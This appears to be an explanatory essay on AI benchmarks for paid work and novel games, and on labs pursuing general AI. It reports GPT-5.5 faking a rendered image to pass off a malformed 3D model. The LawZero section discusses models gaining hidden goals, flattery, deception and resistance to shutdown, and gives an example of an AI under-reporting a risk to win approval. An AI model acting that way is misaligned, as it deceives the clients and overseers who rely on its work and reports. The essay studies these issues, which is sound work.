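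A time horizon is a useful summary only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. This is roughly true in coding, but the Center for AI Safety found from the Remote Labor Index results that it wasn't true of freelance projects in general.

### ARC-AGI-3: games with no market value

ARC Prize takes almost the opposite approach. It wants to measure how efficiently a system learns something new, so it avoids tasks that developers have a reason to train it on. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced its latest test, describes a series of unfamiliar games that nobody would pay an AI to win. The player gets no instructions, so it has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to win.

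ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles. For each level, the human baseline was the median number of actions among those who finished. A system that tries everything until something works will use far more actions than this, which lowers its score even if it wins.

When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, compared with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, GPT-6 Astra received two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%.

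The scores differ because ARC Prize connected the model to the games in two ways. With its Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes from one request to the next. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories, using features that OpenAI built for its own models.

This memory raised Astra's score more than extra reasoning did. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none". Without the adapter, its best score was 62.7%, at the maximum setting.

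Live Science reported that independent researchers attributed Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation. OpenAI says its changes to the harness do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3, and a person playing the games would remember earlier moves too. The higher score reasonably measures what Astra can do with its own tools, but the lower one is the right figure to compare with other companies' models because they were all tested through the same interface.

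With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI for longer. But when it launched the test, it had said that a perfect score would not prove a system was AGI, and it still held that view after testing Astra.

Astra's results on the freelance projects support this caution. It won almost every game but completed only about a fifth of the projects, half as many as Fable 5.2. A test without paid work could replace tests of jobs only if it predicted how well models handle unfamiliar jobs. One model isn't enough to show whether ARC-AGI-3 does this in general, and the freelance projects include a lot of 3D design and video. But Astra's score near 100% in the games did not mean similar success at work.

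### Do high scores lead to finished work?

Tests of paid work may not predict success in an unfamiliar job either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including Fable 5.2, which had just set the record on the Remote Labor Index. One research organisation's work is hardly representative of the economy, but it is the kind of writing and analysis that language models are supposed to be good at.

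Data from inside AI companies also suggest that test scores overstate what AI can do at work. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the length of task that AI completed with 80% success in OpenAI's internal use grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. Naam thinks tests favour clear-cut tasks because a computer has to be able to grade them, whereas real work is messier.

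He may be right, but in this comparison employees choose which tasks to give the AI, and they probably give it harder ones as it improves. If so, its success rate could stay flat while its ability rose. METR's fixed set of tasks doesn't have this problem.

Automatic grading is another reason for the gap. Reed observed that human maintainers would reject almost half the code that automatic graders accept, and the Center for AI Safety found a larger error in freelance work. It built an AI judge and tuned it to agree with people's evaluations of older models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%.

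One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how an automatic judge could make this mistake. The brief asked for a 3D model of a bathroom and realistic pictures made from it. GPT-5.5 built a crude, malformed model and used an image generator to fake a good picture. A judge would have to open the 3D file to notice, and AI agents are still bad at operating design software. The automatic judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so automatic grading can show which of two AI models is better even when it greatly exaggerates how good both are.

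How much an AI with a given score helps an employer also depends on how long its work takes to check. Patwardhan and colleagues considered an expert who lets AI try a task, checks the result and does the task personally if the result isn't good enough. Suppose the task takes seven hours and checking takes one. If half of the AI's attempts are acceptable, the expert spends an average of 4.5 hours, a saving of more than a third. If only one in ten is acceptable, the average is 7.3 hours, which is longer than the task takes without AI.

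Brand and Burnham expect that even AI with near-perfect scores on these tests would change jobs more than replace them. People would spend less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it, as programmers already do.

### What do the tests leave out?

GDPval excludes tasks that depend on physical labour, unwritten know-how, personal data, proprietary software or communication with other people. The Remote Labor Index excludes physical labour, work that needs contact with a client, such as tutoring, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. These exclusions are practical, since work like tutoring can't be graded by opening a file, but they remove much of what people do at work. One Useful Thing's blog post *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* calls the same model "almost" AGI under a definition that covers only intellectual tasks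 at a computer, but concedes that using a computer is just one task among many in most jobs.

Neither test covers unpaid work, such as caring for a parent at home. Even if the designers estimated a wage for it, they would still need a way to judge whether the parent was well looked after. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't use wages, but it can't test this kind of care either, because its tasks involve no people.

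Any fixed sample of tasks leaves out kinds of work that appear later. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork published in November, found that clients were asking freelancers for new combinations of skills. The index's projects are from before this change. Old tasks can also become easier. About 5% of GDPval's public tasks are set at a time that has now passed. One is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model can now look up what happened.

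Most jobs also depend on knowledge of a particular workplace. GDPval's instructions include everything the model needs, while an employee often has to work out what the task is and whom to ask. When Patwardhan and colleagues left out some of this context, the models did worse. The irrelevant files in APEX-Agents make its tasks a little more like real office work, but none of the three tests includes a company's own policies and strategy.

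Tests of paid work don't measure learning, which is their most serious omission for judging generality. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index score only finished work, so they miss how efficiently an AI learns, which is what Chollet wanted to measure. ARC-AGI-3 does measure learning, but only within a game.

A robotics test that Artificial Analysis introduced in November 2026 combines the two. In this simulation, language models control a humanoid robot through ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practises a task five times and keeps only the notes and code it wrote. It then has to do the task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting.

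The same design would work in an office. A tester could let an AI keep a small company's accounts for five simulated months, with corrections from an accountant, then grade its work in the sixth month and at a different company. The test would work equally well at a charity run by volunteers, because it needs unfamiliar work and honest feedback, neither of which requires anyone to be paid.

### What happens when developers train for the test?

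Goodhart's law, which Reed applied to AI that improves itself, also applies to developers who want a high score. If a developer trains a model on tasks like those in a test, the score can rise without the model becoming better at unfamiliar tasks.

This has already affected the ARC tests. The ARC-AGI-3 paper acknowledges that the earlier versions, which were fixed sets of puzzles, became vulnerable as developers collected training data aimed at them. ARC Prize responded by replacing the puzzles with games and keeping some of the games private. The Remote Labor Index likewise keeps 230 of its 240 projects private, and OpenAI has published only 220 of GDPval's 1,320 tasks.

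Keeping a test secret stops a model from memorising the answers, but laboratories can still train the model on similar tasks. They do this for paid work anyway, because customers want the skills. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra had "targeted training for professional environments". When such a model improves on a test of office work, outsiders can't tell whether it has become more general or has only been trained more on office work.

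A company that wants to automate bookkeeping may not care whether a model relies on general ability or on practice. If the model has trained on thousands of invoices and now handles new ones correctly, its score is still useful evidence of how well it does bookkeeping. Training on thousands of imitation ARC games would give a model a high score but no useful skill. Training for the test therefore does more damage to ARC-AGI-3, which is useless once the games are familiar. But for someone who wants to know whether a model is general, practice undermines both kinds of test in the same way.

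Laboratories also have more reason to train for tests of paid work. They spend large sums on simulated offices whether or not anyone publishes a score, whereas the main reason to practise ARC games is publicity. This weaker incentive is an advantage of tasks with no market value, though the advantage shrinks as a test becomes famous. OpenAI, for example, put its 99.9% ARC score in the opening paragraphs of Astra's launch announcement.

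One remedy is to keep collecting new tasks. The Remote Labor Index chose most of its projects from 550 samples bought from freelancers at an average of $41 each, which would have cost around $23,000 in total. A tester could afford to buy recent projects for each new model, though paying experts to grade them would cost more. New projects guard against memorised answers, but most would still be familiar kinds of work. A tester looking for work that a model wasn't trained on would need to know what its training included, which laboratories rarely publish.

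## Which researchers pursue general AI with a different goal?

Several well-known researchers want to build AI as broadly capable as humans, or more so, for reasons other than replacing workers. Some hope to speed up science, while others care most about safety. Many have left large AI companies to start "neolabs", as Kahn (2026) calls them in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*.

### Chollet: finding short programs

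François Chollet, who created the ARC tests and defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, founded the laboratory Ndea with the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop. They want AI that can invent things, as McKay reports in *François Chollet Launches Ndea, a New AI Lab Focused on AGI*. On Ndea's website they describe "a factory for rapid scientific advancement" that would also commercialise its inventions.

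Ndea combines neural networks with program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that solves a problem. Suppose a puzzle has three grids of coloured squares, each drawn before and after the same change, and the player has to make that change to a fourth grid. The computer can combine simple operations, such as rotating a shape or changing its colour, until it finds a program that works on all three examples. Three examples may be enough, because few short programs fit them all.

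The difficulty is the number of combinations. With 100 operations to choose from, there are 100⁵, or 10 billion, programs with five steps. In Chollet's design, a neural network suggests promising operations. If it narrowed each step to five candidates, the computer would have to test only 5⁵, or 3,125, programs. According to The Decoder, the system would also save useful combinations in a library. Once it had saved a five-step routine as a single operation, a ten-step problem that used the routine would take only six steps.

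In *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, Knoop and Chollet (2024) argued that neural networks alone would not solve the ARC puzzles. When OpenAI's o3 model did well on them soon afterwards, Chollet interpreted it as a "deep learning-guided program search" (quoted by Willison), in which the "programs" were chains of reasoning in ordinary language. If Chollet is right about o3, a company that sells AI for office work had developed a version of his idea in a different way. The best scores on ARC-AGI-3 have also come from commercial models such as GPT-6 Astra, rather than from Ndea.

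### LeCun: predicting the physical world

Yann LeCun, who helped develop modern neural networks, left Meta and co-founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs in Paris. He rejects the term AGI because "human intelligence is actually quite specialized" (from a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*). He wants systems that learn how the physical world works, mostly by watching it, and use that knowledge to plan.

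Such a system needs a world model, which predicts what will happen next. *From language models to world models*, an explanation from CNIL, the French data protection authority, stresses that LeCun's version should be able to predict several possible futures.

Raw video is a bad thing to predict. Nobody could forecast the movement of every leaf beside a road, and a driver doesn't need to. AMI therefore trains its models to predict an abstract summary of the next scene and ignore unpredictable details, according to the company statement in Conffab's *AMI Labs* (2026). LeCun calls this design a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. In simplified form, training reduces this error:

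$$\text{error}=\left\lVert P\big(E(x_t),\,a_t\big)-E(x_{t+1})\right\rVert^2$$

- *x*ₜ is what the camera sees now, and *x*ₜ₊₁ is what it sees a moment later.
- *E* is the encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers.
- *a*ₜ is the action the system takes, such as braking.
- *P* is the predictor, a second network that guesses the next list from the current list and the action.

Suppose the list has two numbers, the distance to the car ahead in metres and how fast the gap is changing. The predictor expects (18, −2), and the encoder then produces (17, −2) from the next image. The error is 1² + 0² = 1. The leaves don't affect it, because neither number describes them. (A real encoder finds its own numbers, which rarely have such clear meanings.)

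An encoder could turn every image into (0, 0), which would keep the error at zero but make the model useless. To prevent this, developers add a second term to the training objective that makes the encoder give different images different outputs. To plan, the system tries sequences of actions in the model and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to its goal.

In 2025, when LeCun was still at Meta, the company reported that a model of this type, V-JEPA 2, had learned to control robot arms from 62 hours of robot data after training on a large amount of ordinary video. It picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65–80% of attempts. French Tech Journal associates AMI with a newer model, LeWorldModel, which learns directly from pixels. Moving objects around a table is useful evidence that the method works, but it is far from the full range of human abilities.

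AMI is likely to remain a research organisation with nothing to sell for about five years, according to the encyclopaedia article *Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs*. It plans to develop its models with companies in manufacturing, biomedicine and robotics, and its first partner, Nabla, makes software that writes up doctors' notes. If LeCun succeeds, employers could use world models for the physical work that chatbots can't do. His research could therefore contribute more to full automation than another AI office assistant would, whatever his reasons.

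### Silver and Sutton: learning from experience

David Silver led the work on DeepMind's AlphaGo and AlphaZero. His new London company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to build what he calls a "superlearner". In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, the company's investors Huang and Lin describe an agent that would discover all knowledge through its own experience, from basic movements to intellectual breakthroughs, without pretraining or imitating people.

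Silver developed the idea in a short paper with Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning. The blog post *Era of Experience* (2026) connects the paper to the company. Silver and Sutton argue that an AI that learns only from human data will struggle to go beyond what people know. They want agents that learn continuously for months or years and get their rewards from the world. A fitness agent, for example, could learn from changes in a user's heart rate rather than from a person's opinion of its advice.

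Training an agent without human data is very hard at first. Suppose a task takes ten steps, with 20 possible actions at each, and only one sequence earns a reward. An agent that acts at random has one chance in about 10 trillion of finding that sequence, and until it does, it gets no reward to learn from. Pretrained models largely avoid this problem because they can already roughly predict what a person would do.

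Silver's earlier systems avoided it by playing against themselves. Even a beginner wins about half its games this way, because its opponent is equally weak and improves at the same rate. It is harder to see who the opponent would be in chemistry or medicine. Three of Silver's new colleagues, Chris Apps, Wojciech Czarnecki and Junhyuk Oh, worked with him on AlphaStar, which beat top human players at the video game StarCraft II. Czarnecki has studied how agents learn by competing and cooperating, and Oh was among the first to use AI to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms.

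Huang and Lin write that the agent will learn "in a world built to teach it". Ineffable's approach is therefore open to Reed's objection that simulations leave out whatever their designers don't know. The company is about a year old, and the evidence for its method still comes mostly from games, where the rules are easy to program.

Silver and Sutton don't present job losses as the purpose of their work, but their paper acknowledges that automating human abilities could cause them.

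### Bengio: an AI that predicts without wanting anything

Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, directs research at LawZero, a non-profit in Montréal that is developing a "Scientist AI". The design is based on the idea that a system can understand the world without having preferences about what happens in it. LawZero's researchers treat affordances (ways of acting on the world) and goal-directedness as two components of agency, and they want an AI that can gain knowledge without acquiring goals.

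Bengio's team thinks that training models to imitate people, or to win their approval, can give them goals that nobody intended. The result might be harmless flattery or, in a more capable system, deception and resistance to shutdown.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes two differences in how Scientist AI would learn. First, it would separate claims from facts. If 1,000 web pages state that a supplement cures colds, an ordinary language model learns to write similar pages. Scientist AI would treat them as 1,000 cases of somebody making the claim and look for the best explanation. The supplement may work, or its maker may have paid for the pages.

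The other difference is that training never rewards the system for the consequences of its answers. For example, an AI's prediction that a bank will fail could lead customers to panic and withdraw their money, causing the bank to fail. If training rewarded the AI for being right, it could learn to make predictions that come true because it made them. LawZero would reward the system only for how well its hypotheses explain the data.

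LawZero also argues that training would penalize dishonesty. Under one common scoring rule, a forecaster's penalty is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to what happened. If an AI believes that a plan has a 10% chance of causing harm and reports 10%, its expected penalty is about 0.33. If it instead reports 1% to get the plan approved, its expected penalty is about 0.47. Serious harm would require many such lies, coordinated with each other, so LawZero concludes that under certain conditions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

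This conclusion rests on a mathematical argument, and LawZero has proposed experiments to test its assumptions. The argument covers only the risk that the predictor develops hidden goals. People could still misuse the system, it could make unintentional mistakes, and agents built on top of it could be dangerous.

The predictor alone would not meet the charter's definition of AGI, however much it knew, because it would not be autonomous. LawZero wants it to suggest hypotheses to researchers and to block harmful actions by other companies' AI agents. Blocking harmful actions could indirectly speed up automation, because employers might let agents do more work unsupervised if they had a reliable safety check. LawZero is also researching agents of its own.

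### Safe Superintelligence: research before products

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024. Fortune (2025) quotes the company's promise of "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". SSI says it will improve AI's capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead of them.

In a November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever said that the term AGI became popular as a reaction to "narrow AI", such as programs that could only play chess. He thinks the term goes too far, because people aren't AGIs in the sense of already being able to do everything. They have a foundation of skills and learn the rest. He compared the system he wants to build to "a superintelligent 15-year-old" who knows little but could learn to be a programmer or a doctor.

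Sutskever agreed with Patel that this meant a mind that could learn to do every job, rather than one that already knew how. He expects "a strong force to deploy them in the economy" unless regulation prevents it, and thinks very rapid growth is possible. Patel added that copies of one model could each learn a different job and then pool what they had learned, which human workers can't do. Sutskever's goal differs from Mechanize's, but he expects a similar result if he succeeds.

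SSI has revealed very little about its method. Sutskever said in July 2026 that it focuses on overlooked aspects of how the human brain works, according to The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*. That month, NVIDIA (2026) announced an investment in SSI and a deal that would increase SSI's computing power about tenfold. Sutskever said SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up". NVIDIA invested after seeing some of this research, which is mildly encouraging, but NVIDIA also makes the chips that SSI will use.

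Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has released no models, products or papers in more than two years, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), so outsiders have had nothing to evaluate. One of SSI's investors predicted a launch in August 2026, but it didn't happen. FutureSearch put the chance of any release or announcement by the end of the year at 8%.

Staying out of the market may also become harder. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reports that some investors are thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product. He told Patel that avoiding commercial competition had advantages, but he now saw more value in releasing AI gradually, because people can't imagine powerful AI until they see it.

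### Should AI extend what people can do?

In his 2022 essay "The Turing Trap", the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that developers choose to imitate human workers and could create more value by aiming instead to extend what people can do. If an inventor in ancient Greece had built machines to do all the work of the time, such as weaving tunics and herding sheep, the Greeks would have had plenty of tunics and leisure but no vaccines or aeroplanes. Most of the improvement in living standards since then has come from things that no ancient worker could have made.

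Brynjolfsson thinks incentives favour imitation anyway, partly because governments usually tax work more heavily than capital. In the US, employers pay a payroll tax of 7.65% on most wages, so a worker who earns $50,000 a year costs at least $53,825. A machine that did the same job for $52,000 a year would save the employer $1,825, but only because the government would lose $3,825 in tax.

The "trap" is that people whom machines can replace lose bargaining power, and with it the political influence they would need to change these incentives.

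Brynjolfsson's Greek example is a stronger argument against automating today's jobs than against full automation. Inventing is also work, so machines that could do all work could develop the vaccines too. This objection doesn't affect his point about bargaining power, which doesn't depend on how much the machines produce.

Another reply is that a system able to assist with everything can soon replace the people it assists. An AI that can advise a lawyer on any case must be able to work out what to do in that case. The lawyer may then contribute little except approval, and the employer may decide not to pay for that. In chess, for example, strong players with computers could for some years beat a computer playing alone, but today's chess programs gain little from human help.

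Some tools extend human abilities without replacing people. A microscope reveals things that nobody could otherwise see, but it can't do a biologist's job. Such tools are usually narrow, though. If a system had abilities as broad as a human's, whether employers used it as an assistant or a replacement would probably depend more on taxes, laws and running costs than on the developer's intentions.

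### Should researchers stop aiming at AGI?

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that AGI should not guide the field at all. They name six traps that make it harder to choose good goals:

- "Illusion of consensus": people use the same word for different things, as they did when they argued about GPT-6 Astra.
- "Supercharging bad science": vague concepts make weak experiments look more meaningful than they are.
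- "Presuming value-neutrality": researchers treat AGI as a purely technical matter, although choosing what to build affects who benefits.
- "Goal lottery": a goal can become dominant because of money or circumstance, even if it has little merit.
- "Generality debt": developers put off deciding what a system is for by promising that it will do everything.
- "Normalized exclusion": the field gets used to leaving out people with other kinds of knowledge.

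Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend pursuing several specific goals at once and having a wider range of people choose them. Under this approach, a laboratory might try to halve the time it takes rural clinics to diagnose tuberculosis. It could measure its progress without first agreeing on a definition of intelligence.

Supporters of AGI can answer that general methods have repeatedly produced useful abilities that nobody had set as a goal. GPT-3 can translate, for example, although OpenAI didn't train it specifically to do so. A field with only specific goals might have built a separate program for each pair of languages. This is a good defence of research into general methods but a less convincing defence of AGI as the goal, because researchers can study how machines learn efficiently without agreeing on when they have finished. Dropping the term "AGI" wouldn't change much on its own,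 since LeCun and Sutskever have both criticised it and are still trying to build very general systems.

### Why do the leading models come from companies that sell automation?

Chollet, LeCun, Silver, Bengio and Sutskever are all working towards general AI without wanting to automate the economy, though they have not shown that their goals will get them there. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, written in November 2026, lists the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which all sell AI for ordinary work. His *AI #192* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had topped a leading index the month before.

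There may be reasons for this. Sales pay for computing power, and users find mistakes that developers would not have thought to test for. A company that falls behind also loses customers to competitors, whereas a laboratory with no product can pursue a bad idea for years before anyone notices.

But selling automation doesn't explain all the breakthroughs. Google's researchers invented the transformer when the company made most of its money from advertising, and OpenAI built GPT-3 before it had a large business. Both companies were already strong when the market for AI workers appeared. Good general models are also easy to sell, so some of the sales must result from the models' ability, rather than the other way around. And a ranking of released models leaves out any laboratory that has released nothing, however good its research is.

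Selling products can even hinder research on general AI. Sutskever told Patel that the $3 billion SSI had at the time went further than it seemed, because larger companies use much of their computing power to serve customers and divide the rest among many projects. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power, uses 60 for customers and splits the other 40 equally among ten projects. Each project gets 4 units, so a laboratory with 10 units and one project would have 2.5 times as much for its idea. Jerry Tworek's complaint about fundamental research at OpenAI, which The Decoder reported, fits this account.

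Anthropic's accounts fit this argument less well, since most of its computing power did not go to customers. Patel also pointed out that OpenAI was reportedly spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever's best evidence suggests that new ideas can be tested with little computing power. AlexNet, the 2012 network that began the current boom, ran on two graphics chips, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. He accepts that much more computing power helps in building the best possible system.

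Commercial success has therefore probably helped the leaders stay ahead, but there is only weak evidence that they needed it to discover how to build general models. The newer laboratories have also had little time. SSI, the oldest of the four companies, is only now getting ten times its former computing power.

SSI's next few years will be a rough test of whether AI labs need to sell automation. SSI will show that they don't if it builds a leading model without having sold anything. If it fails with as much computing power as its rivals, the cause might be its lack of customers or Sutskever's ideas. FutureSearch expects SSI to reach the level of a leading model around April 2031, and thinks it may show the public nothing before then.
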